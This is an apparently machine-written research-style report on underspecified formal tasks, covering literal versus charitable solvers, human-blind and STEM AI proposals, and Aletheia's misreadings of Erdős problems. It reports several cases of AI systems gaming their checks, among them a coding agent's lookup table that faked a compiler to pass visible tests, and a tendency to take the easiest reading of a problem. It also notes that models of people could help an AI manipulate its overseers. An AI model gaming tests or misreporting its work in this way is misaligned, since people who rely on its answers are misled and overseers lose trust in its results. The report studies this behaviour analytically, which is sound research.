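# Literal and charitable solving of underspecified formal tasks

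## Formal tasks, their gaps and AI that does not model people

A formal task is a problem stated exactly enough that a mechanical check can decide whether a proposed answer solves it. Examples include theorems written out for a proof checker and programming problems that come with a condition on the output. The statement is the task's *specification*. The *author* is the person or group whose task the specification is supposed to express.

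People who write formal tasks leave things out, mostly what seems too obvious to write down. Another person doing the task would fill in these gaps without noticing, but a machine that works only from the written statement will not. Some researchers want to build very capable AI that knows as little about people as possible, so it matters for AI safety whether a machine must know something about people to fill in the gaps.

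### The sorting task

Suppose an author wants lists sorted and writes "return a list in ascending order". The input is [3,1,2] and the author expects [1,2,3], but has forgotten to require that the output contain the same elements as the input. As a condition on an output list $y$ of length $n$, the specification is

$$y_i \le y_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ with } 1 \le i < n.$$

The lists [1,2,3] and [4,5,6] meet the condition, and so does the empty list, because with $n = 0$ there are no neighbours to compare.

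*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that MIT Lincoln Labs ran on GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutating their code and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. The faulty program was meant to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers out of order.

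A sorting specification can take several attempts to get right. Li goes through four versions in the university lecture *Functional Specifications for Synthesis*. The first requires only that the output be in order, so a program can turn [1,2,3,4,5] into [1,2,3,4,5,6]. The second also requires the output to have the same length as the input, but it still allows [5,5,5,5,5]. The third adds that every input element must occur in the output and every output element in the input. This leaves only [1,2,3] as the output for [3,1,2], but it fails on lists with repeats, since [1,2,3,4,2] can still become [1,2,3,4,4]. The fourth requires the output to be a permutation (a rearrangement) of the input, and this one works. The University of Washington's course slide *Another classic mis-specification* makes the same point with a loop that ignores the array's contents and overwrites them with 1, 2, 3 and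 so on.

Write $S$ for the set of answers that meet the specification and $W$ for the set that the author would accept. The *gap* is $S \setminus W$, the answers that meet the specification but that the author would reject. For [3,1,2], $W$ contains only [1,2,3], and the gap contains every other ordered list, including the empty one. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes code generation in nearly these terms. It defines a program as correct if and only if it belongs to the set that the user would accept. The specification normally picks out a larger set containing that one, so proving that a program meets the specification does not prove that the program is correct. The paper's example is the request "create a file at /some/path", which leaves open the file's contents, owner and permissions. Nobody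 can close this gap by testing directly whether a program is in the user's set, because only the user knows what the set contains.

But freedom in a specification is a gap only when the author cares which option is chosen. If customer records are sorted by surname, the permutation condition doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first, and UT Austin's course text on specifying a sorting program allows either order. This is a gap for an author who had already arranged the records by first name, and who should have asked for a stable sort, which keeps tied records in their original order. The specification is the same whether or not the author cares, so reading it can't settle whether it has a gap.

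A request in ordinary language usually allows several precise versions, or *readings*. "Ascending" can mean that each element is at least as large as the one before or strictly larger. Li's slides use both versions, and under the strict reading no rearrangement of [2,2,1] is ascending. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1,2,3,2,4]. Keeping one copy of each number yields [1,2,3,4], while removing every number that occurs more than once yields [1,3,4]. The *intended reading* is the one the request's author had in mind or would confirm if asked, and Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification has captured it.

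Experts do not reliably catch these gaps. Lahiri reports a specification that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both inputs, and it forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check found that the empty list always satisfies it, because nothing in it requires the shared elements to appear in the result. This is the same mistake as in the sorting example, and replacing one "implies" with "if and only if" fixed it.

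A *literal solver* accepts any answer that meets the specification and uses no other information about what is wanted. Yallop (2025), in a set of Cambridge lecture slides titled *Program synthesis*, gives two descriptions of the task. The first, from a 2017 survey, is to find a program that "satisfies the user intent expressed in the form of some specification". The second, in a logician's terms, is to find a program $f$ such that the specification holds for all inputs. Only the first mentions the user. If the specification requires only that the output be sorted, a literal solver given [3,1,2] may well return [1,2,3], but it may also return the empty list, since it has no grounds for preferring either.

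A *charitable solver* fills gaps by estimating what the author meant. It returns [1,2,3] because people who hand over a list and ask for an ordered one nearly always want the same elements back. An *author model* is the information inside a solver that lets it predict what the author wants, believes or tends to leave unsaid. In this example, the author model is a single fact about people, but how large it would have to be for harder tasks is much less obvious.

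### Why anyone would want AI that does not model people

Much research on making AI safe takes the charitable approach. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers have systems learn them from what people say, do and approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more work on approaches that don't rely on such learning. This report calls the result *human-blind AI*, meaning AI designed to contain as little information as possible about human minds and preferences.

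Their main argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its builders run it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the builders should trust it with the real city depends partly on whether the system models people, because the designs have been tested only by human judgement. If the system has a lot of information about what people find convincing, its designs may be convincing rather than good, and the people auditing them can't tell the difference. If it has information about traffic but none about reviewers, the fact that a design looks good is stronger evidence that it is good. They compare the first case with studying past tests instead of the material, which makes the score a worse measure of what the student knows as it rises.

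Kumar and Garrabrant admit that the problem does not vanish for AI that does not model people. Builders who reject odd designs, adjust the system and run it again are selecting for designs that pass their inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than throughout the system's own search. That seems right, but it does not show how large an advantage such AI has.

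The audit argument also makes gaps slightly less worrying. An empty list, for example, is obviously wrong. A solver that has no idea which errors reviewers miss cannot deliberately choose a wrong answer that will pass review. It can still produce one by chance, and in a transit plan with thousands of parts, a reviewer can easily miss an omission even if nobody tried to hide it.

A good psychological model of the people involved would help a system hide its activity, break into secured computers or persuade its overseers, because it could better predict their mistakes and reactions. Kumar and Garrabrant say that modelling people and manipulating them are close together in the space of possible designs, so a small error could turn a system that does one into a system that does the other, while a system without such a model would need a larger change to become manipulative.

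The argument about bugs assumes that the first very capable system will contain some. If a coding error makes a system pursue an objective without limit when its task was supposed to be bounded, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that objective were puzzle solving than anything tied to human preferences. In their toy case, a system has an accurate account of what people value but a flipped sign, so it pursues the opposite. A related worry is extortion, since a system that cares accurately about human values gives outsiders something to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant also speculate that detailed models of people might be capable of suffering and might behave like agents inside the larger system, though they think the second effect is small.

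Kumar and Garrabrant say that none of this is supposed to be decisive. They also name the difficulty that matters most here, which is that it is unclear how to put such a system to good use. Someone has to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones without bringing human models back in.

The idea is older than their essay. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a page in an online AI safety reference, describes an AI that its builders have kept from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list of simple models permits. ("Genie" here means an AI that carries out a series of limited goals for a user.) Such an AI could still be extremely good at material objects and technology. But the page calls the restriction very severe, because it blocks several obvious ways of working out what users value, even when the AI only has to carry out limited commands. The page also suggests that the AI might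 be allowed a somewhat better model of what its programmers intend, provided the model was too poor to be used to manipulate them. The AI would then have a small author model but otherwise not model people. A commenter on the page found it hard to believe that anyone would accept so large a loss of ability for safety's sake. The commenter also thought that an AI which was safe only until it started thinking about people must already have something deeply wrong with it.

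### STEM AI

The best-known concrete proposal is STEM AI, which Hubinger (2020) describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a model, to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the benefits, chiefly that an AI without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people.

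Hubinger applies the same tests to every proposal, and STEM AI gets a mixed result. One test is whether people would like a model that really did pursue its training objective to the limit. They probably wouldn't like this one, because the best possible solver of STEM problems would likely acquire goals, such as gathering resources, that set it against people. The proposal therefore relies on the sandbox, but a model that considers only STEM problems could still build other models that consider more. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach goals, or ensure that any such search is *myopic*, meaning that it judges outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their later consequences. Not modelling people might make either condition easier to enforce.

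Restricting an AI to STEM also makes it less useful by ruling out much of what people want from AI. Hubinger nonetheless thinks that protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that cannot help align later systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on never modeling people. It could therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building less safe AI, without improving anyone's understanding of how to control such AI.

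Hubinger's assessment does not address who writes the STEM problems, or what a model that knows nothing about people does when a problem has a gap. Technical problems can have gaps too. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that designed an optical system twice as good as the best earlier solutions. It met every formal specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. In another case, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. Nobody had thought to exclude these answers. The carbon problem left out physics that a STEM AI could know. The lens is harder to classify, because it breaks no law of nature and its only fault is that the people who ordered it could not use it.

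### Narrow is not the same as human-blind

Human-blind AI is easily confused with the more familiar idea of narrow, or *domain-restricted*, AI, which reasons about only one subject, such as mathematics or chemistry. Restricting AI in this way has wide support as a safety measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats generality as separate from autonomy and from skill in a domain, and discusses ways to limit generality; its example of high intelligence in a narrow domain is protein folding. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that narrow agents might be safe to operate if the limits on their capabilities make loss of control unlikely enough. Developers could build such an agent by training it on a limited dataset, by *distilling* a general model (training a smaller system to copy part of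 what the larger one does), or by limiting the actions it can take.

Neither work proposes that AI should know nothing about people. Bengio and colleagues count autonomous driving among the narrow applications, and a driving system that could not predict pedestrians would be dangerous. A system distilled from a general model may also inherit some of what that model learned from human writing.

Mathematics shows the difference between domain-restricted and human-blind AI most clearly, because it seems further from human psychology than any other subject. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton names two main ingredients for AI that surpasses mathematicians. One is automatic generation of problems that cover most of the mathematics people care about, for which Hilton thinks current language models may be enough. The other is reliable translation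 from informal mathematics into formal statements. A system built this way could be domain-restricted, working only on theorems, but it would not be human-blind, because its language model learned from human text, its problems reflect human interests, and the translation step trains it to work out what mathematicians mean.

A developer who wanted a human-blind mathematician would have to start instead with axioms and a proof checker, or with a simulated environment. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly judge that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The good record of language models in mathematics is therefore evidence about domain-restricted AI, not about how a human-blind system would interpret a loosely worded problem.

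### The dilemma

Human-blind AI seems to be caught between the two kinds of solver. If it is literal it can return the empty list, and if it is charitable it has to know something about authors, which is what its designers wanted to keep out. As an argument this has four premises:

1. A literal solver returns answers from the gap.
2. A charitable solver needs an author model.
3. There is no third way to fill gaps.
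4. If the solver cannot interpret tasks, handing that job to someone else forfeits usefulness or safety.

The second premise is that a human-blind solver cannot be charitable, and the third is that its only alternative is to be literal. It therefore solves tasks literally, which leads to bad answers by the first premise. The fourth premise rules out having somebody else fix the task beforehand. The argument needs all four premises, so if any of them fails, human-blind AI might still avoid bad answers in some cases.

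The version of the first premise worth testing is that a literal solver returns gap answers often enough to matter, since it is trivially true that it *can* return one. How often it does so depends on how much of $S$ the gap takes up and the order in which the solver searches $S$.

The second depends entirely on what counts as an author model. A few facts about how people use the word "sort" would fill the gap in the example, and would be of little use to anyone trying to manipulate people. If every gap were like that, a solver could be charitable while modeling people hardly at all. Other gaps may require knowing what the particular author is trying to achieve, and the objections of Kumar and Garrabrant begin to apply there.

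The third premise is a claim that something does not exist, so one working counterexample would refute it, and there are three candidates. A *default rule*, fixed in advance, could cover whatever the specification leaves open, for instance by having the solver reuse the input's elements unless told otherwise. A *convention*, a published agreement on what a term or notation means, could supply the permutation condition whenever the word "sort" appears, without a description of anyone's psychology. Or the solver could notice that [1,2,3] and the empty list both meet the specification, and ask the author which one to return.

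The fourth premise concerns a *translator*, a person or system that turns an informal request into a specification for a separate solver. If the translator is a person, the specifications will have the omissions that people make, and expert reviewers may not catch them, as in Lahiri's example. If the translator is an AI that understands people well enough to catch such omissions, then part of the system models people, even if the solver does not. How much this reduces safety depends on what the translator can do with its knowledge and whether anyone can check its specifications before the solver starts work.

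## How a literal solver ends up with an unwanted answer

Several answers may satisfy a specification, and a literal solver returns whichever one its search reaches first or ranks highest. It can therefore return an answer the author did not want without knowing what the author wanted or intending to cheat.

### Counting the answers to the sorting task

Suppose the input is [3,1,2] and the solver considers only lists of up to three elements, each of which is 1, 2 or 3. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 such lists. If a list is ascending, the number of 1s, 2s and 3s in it determines the whole list, so the number of ascending lists of length $n$ is

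$$\binom{n+2}{2} = \frac{(n+2)(n+1)}{2}.$$

For lengths 0 to 3 this gives 1 + 3 + 6 + 10 = 20 lists. The author wants [1,2,3], and a solver that picks uniformly from the 20 returns it 5% of the time.

If the author also requires the output to have the same length as the input, ten lists remain, from [1,1,1] to [3,3,3], and the chance rises to 10%. If the author requires the same elements, only [1,2,3] remains, so the solver's method of selection no longer matters.

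The gap grows quickly with the size of the input. If the input holds the numbers 1 to 10 in some order, there are 92,378 ascending lists of ten numbers from that range, counting those with repeats, and only one is right. But requiring the output to be a permutation of the input rules out all the others, so a huge gap can be easy to close once somebody notices it.

### Three ways of selecting an answer

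Few real solvers pick uniformly at random. Many try the simplest candidates first, and many others keep the candidate with the highest score. The table shows what each rule returns for [3,1,2], where shorter lists count as simpler and a list's score is the sum of its elements. The solver takes lists of equal length in dictionary order.

| Selection rule | Ascending (20 answers) | Ascending, same length (10) | Ascending, same elements (1) |
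|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | [1,2,3] 5% of the time | [1,2,3] 10% of the time | [1,2,3] |
| Shortest first | the empty list | [1,1,1] | [1,2,3] |
| Largest sum | [3,3,3] | [3,3,3] | [1,2,3] |

If a solver picks uniformly from the passing answers, its chance of landing in the gap equals the gap's share of those answers. That share depends on which candidates the solver considers. If it allows lists of up to ten elements, 286 of them are ascending, and its chance of success falls to about 0.3%.

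If a solver takes the easiest answer first, the share doesn't matter. It will return an unwanted answer whenever a single gap answer is easier to reach than every answer the task's author would accept. Degenerate answers are often easier to reach, and Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving the intended outcome. Language models show a similar pattern in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which compares standard tasks with harder versions that offer the same shortcuts but need more honest work. None of the 13 models exploited the shortcuts less often on the harder versions, and some models that had never done so on the standard ones began to. Increases for individual models could be small (Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%), so the evidence is the pattern across models.

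Looking for the simplest answer first can also be the right rule. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) note in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that many of the objects mathematicians find attractive have short descriptions as computer code, while many ugly near-misses may have none. A search that favours short programs is then more likely to find what the task's author wants.

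A score-maximising solver returns a gap answer whenever one outscores every acceptable answer. It can also be right by luck. If the score is the number of places where the list strictly increases, [1,2,3] beats the other 19 lists, but the solver also returns it for the input [2,2,1], where the author wants [1,2,2].

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which following this rule meant discarding a better answer. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks. For each one, a coding agent gets a description and a set of visible tests, which check features one at a time. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. One task was to write a C compiler, and a search program called AIDE chose among the agent's attempts by their scores on the visible tests. One attempt was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the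 hidden ones. AIDE instead selected another attempt by the same agent, a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the test programs and returned outputs computed beforehand with an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Choosing at random between those two attempts would have kept the real compiler half the time. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explores a similar remedy, selecting candidates partly at random instead of always taking the top scorer, and suggests that it helps more where the automatic checker makes more mistakes. The remedy needs enough of the candidates to be acceptable, though, and in the sorting task a uniformly random pick is still wrong 95% of the time.

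### Why a stronger search can do worse

A weak solver that can only swap neighbouring elements of the input always produces a permutation of it, so it reaches [1,2,3] even if the specification requires only that the output be sorted. The solver's limits enforce the permutation condition that the specification omits. If the solver can also delete elements, it can return the empty list, which is sorted too.

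Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. They blame the specification, and conclude that stating tasks correctly matters more as algorithms improve. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block over, which was easier than stacking it.

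More attempts can have the same effect as a better algorithm. Suppose each attempt produces an acceptable answer with probability $p$ and a gap answer with probability $q$, and the solver stops at the first answer that passes. The probability that it has returned a gap answer within $K$ attempts is

$$\frac{q}{p+q}\left(1-(1-p-q)^K\right),$$

which rises with $K$. On an easy task with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, only about 2% of the answers that pass are gap answers. On a hard task with $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.01$, a single attempt usually returns nothing at all. A hundred attempts return a gap answer about 61% of the time and an acceptable one about 6% of the time.

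*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports on language models that kept writing programs until one passed the tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the harder tasks that remained, a passing program was more likely to be wrong, so the rate of false passes rose with the number of attempts. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others.

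*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that each type of checker bug lets through a recognisable class of wrong answers. Even a very simple learning algorithm exploited these classes to score highly with few correct answers. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents flawed scores in four simulated environments, and more capable agents often scored higher while doing worse at the intended task. In some cases, performance on that task dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

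Recent evidence from language models is more mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning trained them to reason at length. The training raised the rate of exploits by 32% to 170%. Letting the trained models reason for longer raised the rate only slightly on average, and lowered it in at least one setting for every model. In SpecBench, longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and often made the worst cases more severe. But stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones, and deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare.

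Zhao and colleagues say stronger models do better partly because they can infer the intended abstractions behind the tests and the description. If that is right, the improvement may not carry over to human-blind AI. These models learned from human text and are somewhat charitable, whereas a literal solver that searched equally well would have only the tests to guide it. However, some of what the models infer is ordinary knowledge of how databases and compilers work, which a human-blind system could also have.

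### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

A literal solver can also produce an unwanted answer when the author has stated every condition. *Reactive synthesis* is the automatic construction of controllers, programs that keep responding to an environment. The author writes down assumptions $A$ about the environment and guarantees $G$ for the controller. The controller must then satisfy $A \rightarrow G$, which means it must provide $G$ if the environment behaves as assumed.

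*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) explains that a controller fails this specification only if $A$ holds and $G$ does not, so it can succeed by making $A$ false. The paper compares this to a coach who promises the owners a win as long as no player gets injured, and then injures one.

Their small formal case is a controller that grants requests. The assumption $A$ is that requests never stop for good and that the environment never repeats a request before the controller has granted it. The controller must grant every request in the next time step. If it never grants anything, then after the first request either another one arrives, which violates the second part of $A$, or none ever does, which violates the first. Either way $A$ is false, so the controller meets the specification by doing nothing.

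Researchers often use a restricted class of specifications called GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1) because computers can solve them efficiently. GR(1) has a stricter version of "if", under which the controller may not break a step-by-step rule before the environment does. This excludes the idle controller when each request must be granted in the next step. But if each request only has to be granted *eventually*, the idle controller succeeds again, because there is no particular step at which it breaks the requirement.

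In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) show the problem in a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. A robot has to keep visiting the lower right and upper left corners forever. A moving obstacle shares the maze and is assumed to keep visiting the other two corners. The intended controller waits until the obstacle has passed through the middle and then sends the robot through.

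Slugs, an existing synthesis tool, instead produced a strategy in which the robot moves into the lower left corner once the obstacle has gone up, and stays there. The obstacle can then never return to that corner, so the assumption about the obstacle is false and the robot never has to go to the upper left.

The repair is an extra requirement called *non-conflictingness*. At every point that a run can reach under the controller, the environment must still have some way to meet its recurring goals. Let $L(f)$ be the runs that are possible under a controller $f$, let $L(A)$ be the runs in which the environment meets those goals, and let $\mathrm{pfx}$ stand for the set of all finite beginnings of runs. The requirement is

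$$\mathrm{pfx}(L(f)) = \mathrm{pfx}(L(f) \cap L(A)).$$

The parked robot fails this test because, once it has parked, the obstacle can never get back to its corner. The author could not have written this requirement as another guarantee, because a guarantee describes what happens in a single run, while non-conflictingness concerns what else could have happened. A run in which the obstacle never goes home is acceptable as long as the robot always left the way home open.

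The standard algorithm repeatedly enlarges and trims a set of positions until it has those from which the robot can win. It ranks the positions to decide where the robot should go next. But it can give the same rank to a position from which the robot can reach its goal and one from which it can only keep the obstacle from reaching the obstacle's goal. Majumdar and colleagues add a loop inside this calculation to require that, while the robot is blocking the obstacle, there is always a possible move by either of them that brings the robot closer to the robot's goal. This removes positions that are good only for blocking, because they have no route to that goal. If the robot could still complete its rounds without the obstacle completing its own, the method adds the missing obstacle goals to the robot's list.

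In all five mazes where blocking was possible, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocked the obstacle. These controllers were much smaller than the repaired ones, with 10 internal states versus 46 in the smallest maze and 397 versus 14,259 in the widest. When the obstacle could move faster and jump over the robot, which made blocking ineffective, the two algorithms produced controllers of more similar size (35 and 50 states in the smallest maze). Blocking is evidently simpler than taking turns. The standard algorithm did not optimize for small controllers, but nothing made it avoid blocking either.

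Specification writers can also check for the problem themselves. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) presents a tool that lists the positions from which a controller can force an assumption to fail. In an example with two robots, one robot could trap the other, and a change to the specification removed every such position.

Non-conflictingness also has limits. It requires only that the environment have some way to meet its goals, and a real environment may be unable to take it. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, an obstacle has to go back and recharge its battery first, but the robot is blocking the way back. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, say the 2019 work solves only the blocking problem. In their example, a vacuum cleaner must keep visiting every room, on the assumption that every door keeps opening. If one door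 stays shut for good, the controller has met its specification and may stop cleaning altogether. Their method prepares a controller for each possible set of working doors and, while the robot runs, shifts towards the one that fits the doors that actually open.

Non-conflictingness requires no model of the particular author, which makes it an early example of repair by default rule. It does not suit every author, however. Bloem and colleagues note that if the environment is an opponent, the author may have intended to force it to break its assumptions.

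### Useless, misleading and harmful answers

The empty list and the lens more than 20 metres thick cause little trouble, because anyone can see that they are useless. A misleading answer looks acceptable, so people may rely on it. A harmful answer does damage when somebody uses it, or while the solver is still searching. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that scored evolving programs by comparing their output with target files. One program deleted the files, after which it and all the others received perfect scores.

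In 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. It almost immediately found solutions that scored nearly perfectly in simulation. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, which counted as no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt became suspicious because the problem should have been harder. The harm from a misleading answer can depend on how people use it, and these designs could have been deadly on a real ship. The algorithm had no information about reviewers, so a search can produce a dangerous answer that looks excellent without knowing anything about the people who will judge it.

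Language models, too, can give misleading answers without deliberate deception. In SpecBench, the most common failure was a program whose parts worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

In pure mathematics, unwanted answers are likely to be useless or misleading. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, on 67 mathematical problems. The search sometimes led to useless, trivial solutions. It also exploited evaluators that checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points. For example, $(x - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 - 0.1$ is positive at every whole number but negative at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so it would pass a check at whole numbers and mislead anyone who trusted the result. A correct proof can also mislead if the formal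 statement is easier than the problem people care about, as has happened with some Erdős problems. The direct harm in such cases is wasted time and a false belief about what is known.

Engineering design can produce all three kinds, because people build the results and the simulator leaves out part of the world. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work correctly on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the assumption is false, and a controller that stops serving planes altogether still meets its specification. This matters for STEM AI because Hubinger's economic case for it rests on protein folding and nanotechnology, where people would act on the answers, rather than on pure mathematics, where a bad answer does the least damage.

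## What AI systems did with loosely stated mathematics problems

Misreadings are easy to count in research mathematics because a mathematician can check whether a proof is valid separately from whether it solves the intended problem. Most of the evidence comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left more than a thousand questions scattered through papers and problem collections.

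In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, though Erdős was dead and could not resolve any remaining doubts. A charitable human reader had therefore already interpreted the problems before the AI systems described here attempted them.

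### Seven hundred open problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues describe the largest trial in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, on all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's site. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a second part checks it in ordinary language, and a third revises it. The cycle stops when the checker approves a solution or the attempts run out.

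The checker approved 212 answers, which human mathematicians then graded. They could not classify 12, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 contained fundamental errors and 63 were valid mathematics. Only 13 of the 63 solved the problem Erdős intended. The other 50, or 79% of the valid answers, satisfied the statement under some reading, but not the intended one.

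Aletheia succeeded on 13 problems. It found new solutions to two and to parts of three others, rediscovered solutions already in print for three, and found published answers to the remaining five. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the new results would make a research paper by itself.

They give two explanations for the 50 misreadings. In some cases, Erdős or Bloom's website had left something out or miscopied the statement, which made the problem too easy. More often, the statement used a term with several accepted meanings. The site defines these terms, but Aletheia had not received the definitions.

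One of their examples is *convolution*, a way of combining two functions $f$ and $g$. Number theorists use the word for both of these sums:

$$\sum_{a+b=n} f(a)\,g(b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{ab=n} f(a)\,g(b).$$

Suppose $f$ and $g$ equal 1 at every positive integer. The first sum then equals $n-1$, the number of ways to write $n$ as an ordered sum of two positive integers. The second equals the number of divisors of $n$, which varies irregularly (7 has two divisors and 12 has six). A question about how these values grow is trivial under the first definition but can be hard under the second.

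Another example is *completeness*. In one common usage, a set of numbers is complete if every large enough integer is a sum of distinct members, and strongly complete if it stays complete after losing any finite number of members. The powers of 2 are complete but not strongly complete, since without the number 1 they produce only even sums. A solver that picks the weaker sense may prove a result that is true but of no interest.

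Aletheia lacked a convention that was published online, so these misreadings are not evidence that it lacked insight into Erdős's thinking. This supports the idea that published definitions can fill many gaps without a model of the author, but only a second run with the definitions included would show how many of the 50 they prevent.

Feng and colleagues say that the longest step was the last one, checking whether each valid solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. This step substantially reduced the count of meaningful successes. Formal verification would not have caught the misreadings, since it tests a proof only against the statement as written.

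### A mistake in Erdős's own paper

The site had copied problem 75 accurately, and the fault was in Erdős's paper. The problem concerns *graphs*, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the smallest number of colours that lets every pair of joined points differ in colour. Erdős asked for a graph with chromatic number $\aleph_1$, the smallest uncountable infinity, but with much simpler finite pieces, in the sense that for every $\epsilon > 0$, every large enough piece with $n$ points contains more than $n^{1-\epsilon}$ points with no lines between them.

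Aletheia's solution uses the fact that points of the same colour are never joined. If a piece with $n$ points needs only $\chi$ colours, then at least $n/\chi$ of its points share a colour, and these form the required set. It is therefore enough to find a graph whose finite pieces need very few colours. A theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020 supplies one in which any piece that needs $k \ge 3$ colours has at least $2^{2^{k-3}}$ points. A piece with $n$ points then needs at most $\log_2 \log_2 n + 3$ colours, so it contains at least

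$$\frac{n}{\log_2 \log_2 n + 3}$$

points with no lines between them. This exceeds $n^{1-\epsilon}$ once $n$ is large.

The proof is correct and the problem it solves is not trivial. But when Feng and colleagues consulted outside experts, they learned that the problem statement had omitted the condition that the graph have only $\aleph_1$ points. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and again in a 1995 article, but another of his 1995 papers gave the faulty version that Bloom's site copied.

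A second Google DeepMind model solved a stronger question from the faulty paper. Its proof had one invalid step, which people repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra axiom. The graph it used has more than $\aleph_1$ points, so the solution works only because the condition is missing. The 1982 paper already contained essentially the same argument for larger graphs, so its question was evidently whether a smaller one would work.

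A careful reader could therefore have found the mistake by comparing the printed versions. This requires knowledge of the literature and a very simple author model, namely the assumption that mathematicians do not present a question as open if they answer it in the same paper.

### The easiest reading

In a second paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a larger group at Google DeepMind reports that Aletheia tends to interpret ambiguous questions in whichever way is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would find that reading obviously unintended. The group likens this to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of a task but not its purpose.

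The count of 50 misreadings does not establish such a preference by itself. The intended versions of open problems are often hard, so most attempts at them fail, while an attempt at an easy version often succeeds. Suppose a solver adopts the intended reading with probability $r$. It solves the intended version with probability $s_I$ and the easy one with probability $s_E$. The share of its valid answers that address the easy version is

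$$\frac{(1-r)\,s_E}{r\,s_I + (1-r)\,s_E}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, $s_I = 0.01$ and $s_E = 0.5$, about 93% of the solver's valid answers are to the wrong problem, even though it chooses the intended reading four times out of five.

Feng and colleagues described behaviour they saw and did not infer it from the totals, so the preference for easy readings may well be real, but they do not say how often it occurred. Aletheia's design would produce a similar result even without this preference. Its checker sends back failed attempts at the hard version and is less likely to send back a valid proof of the easy one, so further rounds of revision favour easy readings.

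### Problem 728

In problem 728, people decided which reading was the intended one while the AI work was still going on. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, gives the history. The problem concerns factorials, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. It asks how large $k = a + b - n$ can be if

$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,k!.$$

For example, $7!\,5!$ goes into $10!\,2!$ exactly 12 times, so $k$ can be 2 when $n = 10$.

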